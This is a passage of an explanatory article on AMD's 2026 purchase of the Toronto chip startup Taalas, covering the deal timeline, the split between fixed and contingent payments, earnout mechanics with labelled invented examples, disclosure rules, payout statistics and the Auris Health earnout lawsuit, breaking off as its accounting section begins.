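# AMD's purchase of Taalas: the $2.9 billion price, the contingent payments and the investors' returns

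## The two companies, the sale and how an earnout works

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a large American designer of computer chips, bought the Toronto startup Taalas in 2026. Taalas designs chips that each run one artificial intelligence (AI) model, which is wired into the circuits. AMD announced the agreement on 6 August without giving a price and completed the purchase on 17 November. It disclosed the price in its quarterly report that November as about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which it owes up to about $1.4 billion only under certain conditions.

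The $2.9 billion is therefore a maximum. How much AMD pays, and how much Taalas's investors receive, depends partly on events after the sale. Buyers and sellers often agree to such terms when the company being sold is young and its product has little commercial history.

### AMD and Taalas

AMD designs processors and pays other companies to manufacture them. For data centres, it sells EPYC central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a server, and Instinct graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once and are the usual hardware for AI. It also supplies ROCm, the software that lets programs use those GPUs, and Helios, a complete rack of AI equipment. AMD ranks second in GPUs, behind Nvidia, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026).

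In the second quarter of 2026, AMD had revenue of $11.5 billion and net income of $2.3 billion (Verdict, 2026). It forecast revenue of about $13 billion for the third quarter (AMD, 2026). Taalas is a modest purchase by comparison. The full $2.9 billion equals a little over three weeks of AMD's second-quarter sales, though it is more than the company's profit for that quarter.

Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive of Taalas, founded the company with several colleagues in 2023. He had earlier founded Tenstorrent, another designer of AI chips. Nichols (2026), in *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas*, described the founders as former AMD employees and Tenstorrent leaders, so the sale returned some of them to a former employer. They had built Taalas with about $219 million of venture capital.

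Taalas designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers fixed by training. An ordinary AI chip keeps them in separate memory and fetches them repeatedly as it computes, which takes time and power. Taalas builds the weights into the transistors, which removes the need to fetch them, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Its first test chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta with about eight billion weights. The chip's published speed is 16,960 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one) while drawing about 200 watts. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), this is roughly 48 times the speed of Nvidia's GPUs and about 8.5 times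 that of the wafer-sized processor from Cerebras, another AI chip company. The main limit is that each chip can only ever run one model. A customer can add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour, but any larger change means manufacturing a new chip.

Taalas has said that its chips can produce results thousands of times faster than existing GPUs, according to *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (권, 2026). The published comparison of the HC1 with Nvidia shows a far smaller advantage, and it used a small model that Meta had released in July 2024, two years before AMD agreed to buy Taalas. Taalas was still preparing chips for larger models at the time of the agreement, so AMD was paying in part for products that did not yet exist.

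### From signing to closing

The purchase of a company usually has two dates. The parties become bound to the deal at signing, and ownership passes to the buyer at closing. In between, the sellers still own the company, and the deal can fail if a condition in the contract isn't met.

Writers often confuse signing a deal with closing it. Nexithon Technologies, for instance, wrote in an article published on 17 October that AMD had bought Taalas in August. On that day AMD had signed a contract but did not own Taalas. The difference matters when calculating the investors' returns because sellers normally receive no money before closing.

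The public record of the deal begins on 6 August 2026, when AMD announced a "definitive agreement" to buy Taalas in *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance Compute Solutions for Rapidly Growing AI Inference Market* (AMD, 2026). The term usually means the binding contract, as opposed to an earlier letter of intent. The announcement gave no price. SiliconANGLE reported that AMD's shares rose about 1.5% after the news, but shareholders did not yet know the price, so the rise does not show whether they thought it was a good one.

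AMD made the purchase subject to "customary closing conditions and regulatory approvals" but did not name the conditions or the regulators. The Investment Canada Act may have applied. It requires a foreign buyer that takes control of a Canadian business to notify the government or, in some cases, go through a review. Canada and the United States also require advance notice of many large mergers. AMD did not say which of these rules applied to the purchase. The deal's completion implies that AMD had the clearances it legally needed, but does not show who gave them or when.

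AMD then disclosed the price in November in its Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company of AMD's size must file this report within 40 days of the end of a quarter. AMD's third quarter ended in late September, so the report was due in early November. AMD had agreed to buy Taalas by then but did not yet own it, so the figures in the report describe a pending purchase.

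The sale closed on 17 November, 103 days after it was announced and within the fourth quarter, as expected. AMD announced the completion that day, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, a report for the South Korean news site iNews24 that also gave the price from the quarterly filing. 박 did not name a specific regulator either.

### What AMD said it was buying

AMD's stated reasons for the purchase were Taalas's technology and people. In its August announcement, AMD described the technology as a way to reduce the computing and memory bottlenecks of general-purpose chips. It planned to integrate the technology into its roadmap of future AI chips and to develop "system-level solutions" that combine it with Instinct GPUs. Vamsi Boppana, the senior vice president who runs AMD's AI group, mentioned the "world-class engineering team" alongside the technology. AMD also spoke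 of retaining and growing Canadian talent. Bajic said that AMD would give Taalas scale, engineering resources and global reach.

Boppana gave a similar explanation when the deal closed. In a statement that 박 reported, he said inference was changing quickly and customers needed a range of hardware suited to their different tasks. AMD still planned to include Taalas's technology in its accelerator roadmap and in systems with Instinct GPUs, and to link it with AMD's CPUs, software and Helios racks.

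AMD's wording leaves the product vague. The company could sell a separate Taalas chip that sits next to a GPU in the same rack, or it could build hardwired circuits into a future Instinct accelerator. Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) said the aim was to bring the technology into the Instinct family, which sounds closer to the second option. LeMagIT's reading seems safer. It said three days after closing that it was still unknown how AMD meant to combine the technology with the rest of its catalogue.

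The market partly explains why AMD, which sells flexible chips, would want inflexible ones. StorageReview's *AMD to Acquire Taalas, the Toronto Startup Building Silicon Around One Model* tied the purchase to AI's shift into real-time, high-volume use, where efficiency and moving data in and out of memory matter more. A business that sends the same model millions of similar requests a day may not mind that the chip can run nothing else, provided the model stays useful long enough to recover the cost of making the chip.

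Nexithon Technologies doubted that a hardwired chip would stay useful for long enough, since leading models appear every few months and the chip starts to age as soon as it works. The analysis firm Futurum was more hopeful. It argued in *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) that AMD was also buying a design cycle that turns a model into a chip in two months, along with founders who already know AMD's instruction sets (the basic commands that its processors carry out). Futurum added that AI agents were making it much cheaper to start a new chip design. If the two-month figure holds for large models, ageing becomes a smaller problem. But each new model still needs its own chip, and a customer who wants the newest model every season will probably stay with GPUs.

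AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also seems to see Taalas as an addition to AMD's main business, not a replacement for it. In July, a few weeks before the announcement, she said that no single kind of chip suits every purpose, but predicted that GPUs would keep most of the AI chip market because they can adapt easily to new models.

AMD was not the only company buying inference hardware, and 권 listed several related deals. In December 2025 Nvidia bought the assets of Groq, a startup that makes fast inference chips, for about $20 billion, and has since launched a dedicated inference chip. In July 2026 AMD agreed to build Cerebras's chips into its own systems before the end of the year. AMD's earlier purchases include the AI developer Silo AI for $665 million and the server maker ZT Systems for $4.9 billion, both in 2024, and the inference software company MK1 in 2025. Even at the full $2.9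 billion, the price of Taalas falls between those of Silo AI and ZT Systems.

### The fixed part, the contingent payments and the earnout

The headline price of $2.9 billion is the most AMD may pay for Taalas. Up to about $1.4 billion of it is contingent payments, which AMD owes only if certain conditions are met. The fixed part, about $1.5 billion, does not depend on those conditions.

The best-known form of contingent payment is the earnout, a contract term that requires the buyer to pay the sellers more after the purchase if the business reaches agreed goals, such as a level of sales or the completion of a product. Earnouts are useful mainly when the two sides disagree about how the business will perform.

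An invented example in round numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a startup has one unfinished chip. Both sides agree that the company is worth $100 million if the chip works and $60 million if it does not, because the engineers and patents have a value of their own. They disagree about the odds. The owners think that the chip has a 75% chance of working, and the buyer thinks 25%. Each side can then work out what the company is worth today by weighting the two outcomes:

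- Owners: 75% × $100 million + 25% × $60 million = $90 million
- Buyer: 25% × $100 million + 75% × $60 million = $70 million

The owners want at least $90 million and the buyer will pay at most $70 million, so no fixed price will satisfy both unless one of them changes its mind about the chip.

Now suppose that the buyer offers $60 million at closing and a further $40 million if the chip passes an agreed test within two years. The owners, who think the test is likely to succeed, count the offer as $60 million plus 75% of $40 million, which is $90 million. The buyer expects it to cost $60 million plus 25% of $40 million, which is $70 million. Each side has reached the figure it wanted, and neither has had to persuade the other. (The sum ignores the two-year wait and any dislike of risk, both of which would make the promise worth somewhat less to the owners.)

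The earnout also shifts risk from the buyer to the former owners, who bear it after they have handed over the company. If the buyer had paid a fixed $90 million and the chip then failed, the buyer would have lost $30 million. Under the earnout, the buyer pays what the company turns out to be worth, which is $60 million if the chip fails and $100 million if it works.

In the terms used for Taalas, the invented deal has a headline price of $100 million, made up of a fixed part of $60 million and a contingent payment of up to $40 million. A newspaper could fairly call it a $100 million sale on the day it closed, even though the owners had received only $60 million and might never receive the rest.

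## What makes up the $2.9 billion

The $2.9 billion price in AMD's Form 10-Q for the quarter ended 26 September 2026 already includes the contingent payments, as 박 reported from the filing. If they were added on top, AMD could owe up to about $4.3 billion.

### The fixed and contingent parts

About $1.5 billion of the headline price is fixed, and contingent payments make up the rest, as much as 48% of the total.

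These figures are approximate because AMD rounded both the price and the contingent payments. A price of "about $2.9 billion" could be anywhere from $2.85 billion to $2.95 billion, and the contingent payments could be anywhere from $1.35 billion to $1.45 billion. The fixed part could therefore be between $1.4 billion and $1.6 billion, and the contingent share between 46% and 51%. About half of the price is contingent, but the fixed part is not necessarily larger than the contingent part.

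The $2.9 billion price is a maximum, but headlines about the deal mostly left out the words "up to". Webrazzi's headline said that AMD had bought Taalas for about $2.9 billion. The headline on 박's article gave the full sum as 3.8 trillion won, although the article explained that part of it was conditional. Someone who reads only the headline will think that Taalas's owners have already received nearly twice what AMD has firmly promised them.

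### Cash, stock and the share price

The price is also split between cash and stock, but the reported terms don't include the amount of each. The fixed part could be all cash and the contingent payments all stock, or the reverse, or each could be a mixture.

AMD could have paid in cash alone. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the previous quarter lists $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments on 27 June, more than four times the headline price. Buyers often use stock anyway, to keep cash for other purposes and to give the sellers a stake in how the buyer does afterwards. That stake is useful when some of the sellers are engineers the buyer wants to keep.

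Unlike cash, the buyer's stock can change in value between signing and closing. If the contract fixes the number of shares, their total value changes with the share price. The contract can instead fix a dollar amount, which the buyer converts into a number of shares near closing.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $1 billion in stock when its shares trade at $500, which is 2 million shares at signing. The table shows what happens under each kind of contract if the share price changes before closing.

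| Share price at closing | Contract fixes 2 million shares: value to the sellers | Contract fixes $1 billion: shares the buyer issues |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $800 million | 2.5 million |
| $500 | $1 billion | 2 million |
| $625 | $1.25 billion | 1.6 million |

If the contract fixes the number of shares, the sellers gain or lose as the buyer's share price moves. Fixing the dollar amount instead shifts that risk to the buyer's existing shareholders, because if the share price falls, the buyer has to issue more shares, and each existing share then represents a smaller piece of the company. As a compromise, some contracts include a collar, which fixes the dollar amount only while the share price stays within an agreed range.

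As an illustration, if half of the fixed part, $750 million, was in stock and the contract set the number of shares, a 10% fall in AMD's share price between signing and closing would have cost the sellers $75 million, or 5% of the fixed part. If the contract instead set the dollar value of the stock, they would have lost nothing from the fall.

The choice also affects whether $2.9 billion is a firm maximum. If the contract fixes a number of shares and AMD's share price rises, the package can end up worth more. This matters most for any contingent payments in stock, because the sellers may wait much longer for those and the share price has more time to move. So $2.9 billion is the maximum at the share price AMD used to calculate it, which the reported terms do not identify.

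### The World Labs comparison

AMD's purchase of World Labs, from the same months, shows how a price in stock can change. World Labs develops world models, AI systems that represent three-dimensional spaces. AMD announced in late September 2026 that it would buy the company. Deutscher (2026), in *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*, gave the price as $8.2 billion, and Telecompaper's *AMD completes World Labs takeover* reported that AMD would pay entirely in stock.

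When the deal closed in November, AMD issued 14,978,322 shares, worth about $8.0 billion. This was about $200 million, or 2.4%, less than the announced value. Dividing each amount by the number of shares gives the share price that it implies:

- Announced value: $8.2 billion ÷ 14,978,322 = about $547 a share
- Value at closing: $8.0 billion ÷ 14,978,322 = about $534 a share

The simplest explanation is that AMD and World Labs agreed on a number of shares in September and AMD's share price then fell by about $13. Every $10 change in the share price changes the value of those shares by about $150 million.

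The figures do not prove that the contract worked this way, however. Contracts for a fixed dollar amount often convert it into shares at an average price over several days or weeks. If that average was $547 and the share price was $534 on the day of closing, the figures would be the same. AMD may also have set aside part of the $8.2 billion for awards to World Labs employees, which would not appear among the shares issued at closing. Because of rounding, the gap could be anything from about $100 million to $300 million.

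News reports of the World Labs closing still used the September figure. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) called the purchase a "USD 8.2 billion acquisition", and Telecompaper also gave a price of around $8.2 billion. That figure was only slightly too high. A similar error for Taalas would probably be smaller in dollars, because the deal is smaller and part of the payment is cash. The conditions on the $1.4 billion create far more uncertainty than AMD's share price does.

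### What the reported terms leave out

Even without the contingent payments, the amount Taalas's shareholders receive may differ from the fixed part of the price. Contracts to buy private companies usually contain several terms that change how much the sellers receive or when. The reported figures do not show whether Taalas's contract has such terms.

Most such contracts adjust the price for cash and debt. The two sides agree on a price for the business as if it had neither, and at closing the buyer adds the company's cash and subtracts its debt. If Taalas still had $50 million of its investors' money and no debt, for example, AMD would pay an extra $50 million. AMD's $2.9 billion figure may or may not include an estimate of this adjustment.

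The price is usually adjusted for working capital as well, which is roughly the stock of parts and products plus the money customers owe, minus the company's unpaid bills. The adjustment is often small for a young company with few sales, but it can be large for other companies. AMD's cash flow statement for the first half of 2026 includes a $243 million payment for a working capital adjustment on a business it had sold.

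Buyers also tend to hold back some of the money to cover claims against the sellers. The sellers promise in the contract, for instance, that the company owns its patents and has paid its taxes. If a promise is false, the buyer can recover its loss from the money held back. The sellers receive whatever is left after an agreed period, often a year or more. If AMD held back 10% of the fixed part, the sellers would receive about $150 million late and might never receive some of it. Unlike an earnout, a holdback does not require the business to achieve anything new.

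Employee stock options could make a larger difference. Startups usually pay their staff partly in these options, which give the right to buy shares at a set price. Employees who have earned their options normally share in the sale price with the investors. For options not yet earned, the buyer often substitutes awards of its own stock, which employees receive only if they stay. AMD has said it wants to keep Taalas's engineers, so it had a reason to offer such awards. If AMD counted them in the $2.9 billion, the investors' share is smaller than the headline price suggests. If it granted them separately, the full cost to AMD is higher than $2.9 billion.

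The sellers' costs also come out of the price. Taalas would have needed lawyers for the sale and probably an investment bank, and a company being sold normally pays these advisers from the proceeds before its shareholders receive anything.

AMD may publish more detail in its annual report for 2026, its first regular financial report to cover a period after the closing. After it bought ZT Systems, AMD listed the cash, the stock and the contingent payments separately. A similar list for Taalas would show how much of the price was stock, but probably not what each group of sellers received.

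### Why AMD could leave out the price in August

AMD announced the purchase three months before it disclosed the price. US rules allow this if the purchase is small enough relative to the buyer. A listed company must report a contract outside its ordinary business within four business days if the contract is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider the information important. The law sets no fixed dollar threshold, so a $2.9 billion purchase could be material for a small company but not for a very large one.

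The headline price equals 3.4% of AMD's total assets, which were $84.5 billion at the end of June, and the fixed part equals 1.8%. AMD's third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion, 45% more than a year earlier (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*).

The $2.9 billion headline price is about a third of 1% of the value of AMD's shares. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares in late July, worth about $870 billion at the $534 a share implied by the World Labs closing. At the same valuation, the 1.5% rise in AMD's shares after the August announcement would be worth about $13 billion, more than four times the most that AMD may pay for Taalas.

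Two other US reporting rules do use fixed thresholds, and Taalas falls well below both:

- A company must report a completed purchase if it paid more than 10% of its total assets. For AMD, that would be about $8.4 billion.
- A company must promptly report a private sale of its own stock if the new shares come to 1% or more of those already outstanding. For AMD, that would be about 16.3 million shares. Even if AMD paid the whole $2.9 billion in stock, it would need only about 5.4 million shares at $534 each.

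World Labs came closer to both thresholds but stayed just under them. Its $8.2 billion price was 9.7% of AMD's total assets at the end of June, and the 14,978,322 shares were 0.92% of those outstanding. This may help explain why the World Labs price, unlike the Taalas price, was public from the start.

AMD's November quarterly report was a natural place to disclose the price because it was the first to cover the signing of the Taalas contract. The previous report covered the June quarter, which ended almost six weeks before the signing. By November, AMD had also agreed to buy World Labs. Together the two purchases could cost about $11.1 billion, or 13% of AMD's total assets in June, which is harder to treat as a minor expense than the price of Taalas alone.

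## What the contingent payments depend on

AMD has disclosed that it may owe up to about $1.4 billion more for Taalas, but the public record does not show what conditions would trigger the payments. 박, who took the terms from AMD's November quarterly report, wrote only that AMD pays this money "depending on whether certain conditions are met" (translated from Korean). AMD's August announcement included no payment terms, and neither did the statement on the closing that 박 reported.

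AMD may never name the conditions. When it bought the server maker ZT Systems in March 2025, the price included $361 million of contingent payments. AMD later reported that it had settled them in October 2025 "upon full satisfaction of the applicable contingencies", but did not explain there what the contingencies were.

The conditions below are therefore possibilities. Buyers of technology companies commonly use each of them, and each would make some sense for Taalas, but the actual contract may contain one, several, or something else.

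### Technical milestones

A technical milestone triggers a payment if a product does a specified thing by a specified date. Such a milestone would suit Taalas because its chips for larger models were unfinished when AMD agreed to buy it.

The contract could tie the payments to any of several stages of chip development. A chip designer first sends the finished design to a factory, a step called tape-out. Engineers test the first chips when they come back some months later, and if the chips work, the factory starts volume production. Tape-out is easy to verify but proves only that a design exists. Volume production proves much more, but it comes later and depends on the factory as well as the designers.

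A test of working chips could measure speed and power, using the published figures for Taalas's first chip, the HC1, as a baseline. It would also need to measure accuracy, because storing each weight less precisely can make a chip smaller and faster but may make the model's answers worse. The contract could require the chip's answers to match those of the same model on a GPU to within an agreed margin.

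Model size is probably the harder part. According to Futurum, the HC1 has 53 billion transistors for its roughly eight billion weights, or six to seven per weight. At the same ratio, a model with 100 billion weights would need about 660 billion transistors, or 12 to 13 chips like the HC1. A denser design would need fewer chips. Either way, reaching a milestone for a large model would probably depend on how well Taalas can both hardwire chips and link them together.

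After closing, the former owners control little of this. AMD sets the budget and decides which engineers work on the project. Production depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes the HC1. In its August announcement, AMD listed late or insufficient deliveries from outside manufacturers among the general risks to its plans.

Taalas can miss a milestone even if its technology works. Correcting a flaw in the first chips can take months, and a good chip that arrives a month after the deadline earns the former owners nothing unless the contract allows extra time. If the contract names a particular model, customers may want a newer one by the test date. AMD would then have a sound business reason to move the engineers to the newer model, and the former owners would lose their payment. A contract can avoid this by specifying the model's size instead of naming the model.

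### Revenue and customer targets

Earnouts most commonly use revenue as their measure. SRS Acquiom (2025), a company that represents selling shareholders after a sale, found that 65% of the earnouts in its 2024 deals used revenue and 13% used earnings. These figures exclude life sciences, where payments often follow the progress of a drug or device. Sellers tend to distrust earnings targets because the buyer can reduce earnings by charging more of its own costs to the acquired business. An earnings target would also be odd for a company as young as Taalas.

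A revenue target for Taalas would need a careful definition of revenue, because AMD plans to build the technology into its own accelerators and combine it with Instinct GPUs. Suppose the target is $1 billion and AMD sells an accelerator that includes Taalas's circuits for $30,000. If the whole price counts toward the target, AMD reaches it after selling about 33,000 accelerators. If the contract credits Taalas with a tenth of the price, AMD has to sell about 333,000. Whether AMD owes the payment could therefore depend on how the contract defines revenue.

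A customer target avoids some of this. For example, AMD might owe money once a large cloud company orders Taalas chips or a leading AI developer agrees to have its model hardwired. But customers can cancel orders, so a cautious buyer would count only chips that the customer has received and paid for.

AMD controls most of what determines sales of Taalas chips. It sets the price and decides what its salespeople promote. It can also include a Taalas chip in a Helios rack at a discount, which lowers the revenue that counts toward the contingent payments. Many customers could run their model on either a Taalas chip or an Instinct GPU, and GPU sales would not count toward those payments.

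AMD has the most reason to delay sales when they are close to the threshold. If another $10 million order would trigger a $500 million payment, AMD would save a great deal by letting the order slip past the deadline. The founders, if they still run the unit, would want to reach the target, and could cut prices to win sales that count toward it but lose money for AMD.

At AMD's third-quarter rate of sales, the target of $1 billion from Taalas over two years would also be less than 1% of AMD's total, so a shortfall that cost the former owners hundreds of millions of dollars would barely affect AMD's results.

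### Continued employment

Some of the contingent payments could also depend on Taalas's founders and engineers staying. AMD has said that it wants to keep them. BetaKit (2026) noted that Taalas was AMD's second purchase of a Canadian AI chip firm in just over a year. In the first, in 2025, AMD took on the engineers of Untether AI, a Toronto company that also designed inference chips, but not its products, which Untether then stopped supplying and supporting.

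Retention is easy to measure because the contract lists certain people and a date, and AMD can check its payroll to see who is still there. Whether the condition applies to each person or to the group matters more. An engineer who leaves loses only their own payment if the condition is individual, but under a group condition AMD might owe the whole sum only if, say, 32 of 40 listed engineers remain after two years. A ninth departure would then cost everyone the money, including the 31 engineers who had stayed.

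The engineers decide whether to resign, but AMD can dismiss them or make their jobs unpleasant. Contracts often treat an employee whom the buyer dismisses without good cause as if they had stayed. Some do the same for an employee who resigns after a pay cut or a forced move.

Rival chip companies could hire the engineers away, perhaps by compensating them for the payment they would lose. The fixed part of the price may make some founders rich enough not to need the contingent payments. The founders have also left AMD before.

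Venture investors have little influence over whether an engineer stays, so payments of this kind usually go to the employees themselves. If part of the $1.4 billion depends on employment, Taalas's investors may have no claim to that part. (Such payments also affect AMD's accounts, because money that an employee loses by leaving generally counts as pay and not as part of the price.)

### An invented payment schedule

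A contract can combine several conditions. The schedule below is an invented example that divides the $1.4 billion among three conditions.

| Payment | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | Taalas chips run a model with at least 100 billion weights at an agreed speed and accuracy | End of 2027 |
| $500 million | AMD's revenue from Taalas chips reaches $1 billion in total | End of 2028 |
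| $300 million | At least 80% of the listed engineers still work for AMD | November 2028 |

If each payment is all or nothing, AMD's total cost depends on which conditions fail:

| Result | Contingent payments | Total, including the fixed part |
|---|---|---|
| No condition fails | $1.4 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Only the employment condition fails | $1.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Only the revenue condition fails | $0.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
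| Only the chip condition fails | $0.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| The chip and revenue conditions both fail | $0.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| All three conditions fail | Nothing | $1.5 billion |

The chip condition is unlikely to fail alone. If the chip misses its test by a wide margin, AMD will probably miss the revenue target too, because it could hardly sell $1 billion of chips that do not work well. Some of the engineers may also leave a struggling project.

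This link between the conditions changes the odds. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being met. If they were independent, the chance of full payment would be 70% × 70% × 70%, or about 34%, and the chance of no payment would be about 3%. If they were always met or missed together, the chance of full payment would be 70% and the chance of no payment 30%. The average payment is $980 million in both cases, but the second is much riskier for the sellers. Taalas's real conditions, if it has several, probably fall between these extremes.

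The sellers can reduce their risk by negotiating a sliding scale. If revenue reaches $900 million, they get none of the $500 million tied to revenue under the all-or-nothing schedule, but would get 90% of it, or $450 million, under a proportional one. A proportional schedule would also give AMD less reason to delay a sale near the threshold.

### Why AMD and Taalas might agree to this

Buyers and sellers usually agree to an earnout because they disagree about price, and such disagreement is still common. In PitchBook's *More than 1 in 5 startup acquisitions include an earnout provision* (2026), Kip Wallen, a senior director at SRS Acquiom, described a continuing gap between what startups think they are worth and what buyers will pay.

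Taalas fits this explanation well because it had shown it could hardwire a small model, but much of its value depended on whether the method would work for large ones.

The size of the contingent payments also suggests a wide gap between the two sides' views of the technology. In SRS Acquiom's figures for 2022 to 2024, the median earnout was between 30% and 34% of the payment at closing. Taalas's contingent payments are about 93% of the fixed part, or between 84% and 104% allowing for rounding. However, if much of the $1.4 billion is meant to keep the engineers, its size is weaker evidence of disagreement over the technology.

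Earnouts can also help when the seller knows more than the buyer. An owner who knows of a hidden flaw will prefer cash at closing, so an owner who agrees to wait for half the price gives the buyer some reassurance. This matters less for AMD than for most buyers, because it designs chips and could test the HC1 in its own laboratories. AMD would have found it harder to judge progress on the unfinished chips, and an earnout would have protected it if it misjudged that progress.

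AMD, however, knows its own product plans and how much money and factory capacity it is likely to give Taalas, which the sellers do not know. Sellers who worry about this will value the contingent payments less, which makes an earnout less effective at closing the gap in price.

Retaining staff is another plausible reason for the earnout, but stock awards for the engineers could do that without one. An earnout for all shareholders is an inefficient way to retain people because much of the money goes to investors instead of engineers.

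An academic study by Cain, Denis and Denis, *Earnouts* (2011), supports some of these explanations. They examined American acquisitions from 1994 to 2003 and found that earnouts averaged about a third of the price and varied widely in size, length and performance measure. They concluded that buyers and sellers design earnouts to deal with two problems, which also exist at Taalas. One is uncertain value, and the other is moral hazard, the risk that one side will act against the other's interests when the other cannot easily check or prevent it.

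Bates, Neyland and Wang emphasised a different motive in *Financing Acquisitions with Earnouts* (2018). An earnout lets the buyer pay later, so it works somewhat like a loan from the sellers, and they found that buyers with limited access to finance were more likely to use one. AMD had large bills ahead at the end of June 2026, including $30.3 billion of firm purchase commitments, but it had little need to borrow from Taalas's shareholders. It had far more cash than the purchase required and had borrowed nothing from a $5.0 billion bank credit line.

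### How often earnouts pay

Earnouts are fairly common but not standard. They appeared in 24% of private-company acquisitions outside life sciences in 2025, up from 19% in 2014, according to SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends*. For acquisitions of venture-backed startups, PitchBook put the share at 21% in 2022, 31% in 2023, when startups had trouble raising money, 26% in 2024 and 22% in 2025.

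Private equity and venture capital funds made $51.32 billion of sales that included an earnout in the year to 31 October 2025, more than in any full year since at least 2018 (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2025). That figure is the total value of the deals, including what the buyers paid at closing, so the earnouts themselves were worth less.

Most of the money that buyers promise in earnouts does not reach the sellers. In SRS Acquiom's *2026 M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends*, buyers had paid something in 59% of deals outside life sciences, but only 21% of the maximum amount across all those deals. The difference comes mainly from partial payments. If every earnout had been the same size, those that paid anything would have paid about 36% of their maximum on average.

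At that 21% rate, AMD would pay about $290 million of the $1.4 billion, for a total price of about $1.8 billion. This is a rough guide at best because the evidence comes from quite different deals. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence, an identical 21% figure came from 100 recently closed deals that SRS Acquiom analysed in 2024. The 2026 figure may come from the same deals, and 100 is a small sample for predicting a single large earnout.

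Taalas is also much larger than the usual company in SRS Acquiom's data. The firm's main study of contract terms, *2026 M&A Deal Terms Study* (Wallen, 2026), covers more than 2,300 private companies acquired between 2020 and 2025 for a total of $569 billion. The average price was about $250 million, less than a tenth of Taalas's headline price. The study includes only deals in which SRS Acquiom provided services, so it is not a random sample. SRS Acquiom cautions that deal size and industry can make a large difference.

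Leaving out life sciences may also matter, because a payment that depends on a new chip passing a technical test is more like one for a new drug or medical device than one tied to a software company's sales. If Taalas's conditions are mostly technical, the general payout rate may be a poor guide to them.

AMD's record is better than average, though it is short. AMD settled the ZT Systems payments seven months after closing, with every condition satisfied. But those payments were only about 8% of the $4.4 billion purchase price, compared with almost half for Taalas, and the conditions may have been easy to meet.

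AMD may also receive an earnout as a seller. In October 2025 it sold ZT's manufacturing business to Sanmina, an electronics manufacturer, which may owe AMD up to $450 million more through 2028. By June 2026 AMD had recorded $348 million of this as money it would probably receive. It therefore expected at least 77% of the maximum, a far higher share than sellers usually get.

SRS Acquiom's *SRSA 2025 Deal Terms Study* (2025) found a median earnout period of 24 months, although periods were getting shorter. If Taalas's earnout lasts 24 months from closing, its sellers could be waiting until November 2028. If they miss an early milestone, they could still receive a later payment, unless the contract makes that payment depend on the earlier milestone.

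### Disputes over the buyer's control

Many disputes about earnouts arise because the buyer controls the business after closing. The sellers' payment depends on decisions they no longer make, and the buyer saves money if the business falls just short of its target. *M&A Annual Review 2025*, by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, identified the buyer's support for the business after closing as a particular source of conflict.

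Sellers usually try to protect themselves with promises in the contract. Many contracts require the buyer to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones. The phrase has no single meaning, so the contract has to set a standard, such as the efforts of similar companies or the buyer's treatment of its other products. Sellers can also ask for a minimum budget or for acceleration, which requires the buyer to pay early if it sells or closes the business. Without such promises, a buyer is generally free to run the company as it likes, as long as it does not act in bad faith to avoid paying.

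The sale of Auris Health shows how much can depend on the wording. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion at closing and promised up to $2.35 billion more, mostly for regulatory approvals by set dates. The contingent payments made up 41% of the maximum price, compared with 48% for Taalas. Johnson & Johnson also promised to support Auris's main robot, iPlatform, as it would its own priority devices.

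After closing, Johnson & Johnson made iPlatform compete with a surgical robot it was already developing, and then combined the two projects. iPlatform missed its milestones, and the former shareholders sued. In September 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many American corporate disputes, ruled that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise and had committed fraud over one of the contingent payments. The court awarded the former shareholders more than $1 billion.

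In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of this ruling but reversed one part. The contract had tied the first iPlatform payment to a particular type of approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, but the agency later required a different type. The trial judge had held that the contract implied a duty to pursue the milestone by the new route. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the sellers could have foreseen the problem and negotiated a term to cover it. It sent the case back to the trial court to recalculate the damages.

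AMD's plans for Taalas raise a similar risk. AMD also sells a competing product, the Instinct GPU, and intends to integrate Taalas's technology into its own range. If a milestone requires a separate Taalas chip and AMD instead puts the circuits inside an Instinct accelerator, the technology could succeed without the milestone being reached. The sellers' claim to the payment would then depend on whether the contract covered that possibility and what efforts AMD had promised to make.

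Even sellers who win in court may not receive the full amount. Morrison Foerster described another case, in which a buyer ended a product programme that could have earned the sellers $800 million. The court found that the buyer had not made commercially reasonable efforts, and in 2025 it set damages by multiplying each milestone payment by the probability that the programme would have reached that milestone. If a court did the same for Taalas and gave each condition a 40% chance of being met, the sellers would receive $560 million of the $1.4 billion, probably after years of litigation.

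## How AMD accounts for the contingent payments

AMD has to value the contingent payments long before it knows whether it will owe them. US accounting rules require a buyer to estimate what such payments are worth on the day it takes over a company, and to count that estimate as part of the price. The price in AMD's accounts will therefore probably fall between the fixed $1.5 billion and the headline $2.9 billion.

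### The rules for buying a business

The rules for contingent payments are in ASC 805, the US accounting standard on business combinations. They apply from the day the buyer gains control, which for Taalas was 17 November 2026.

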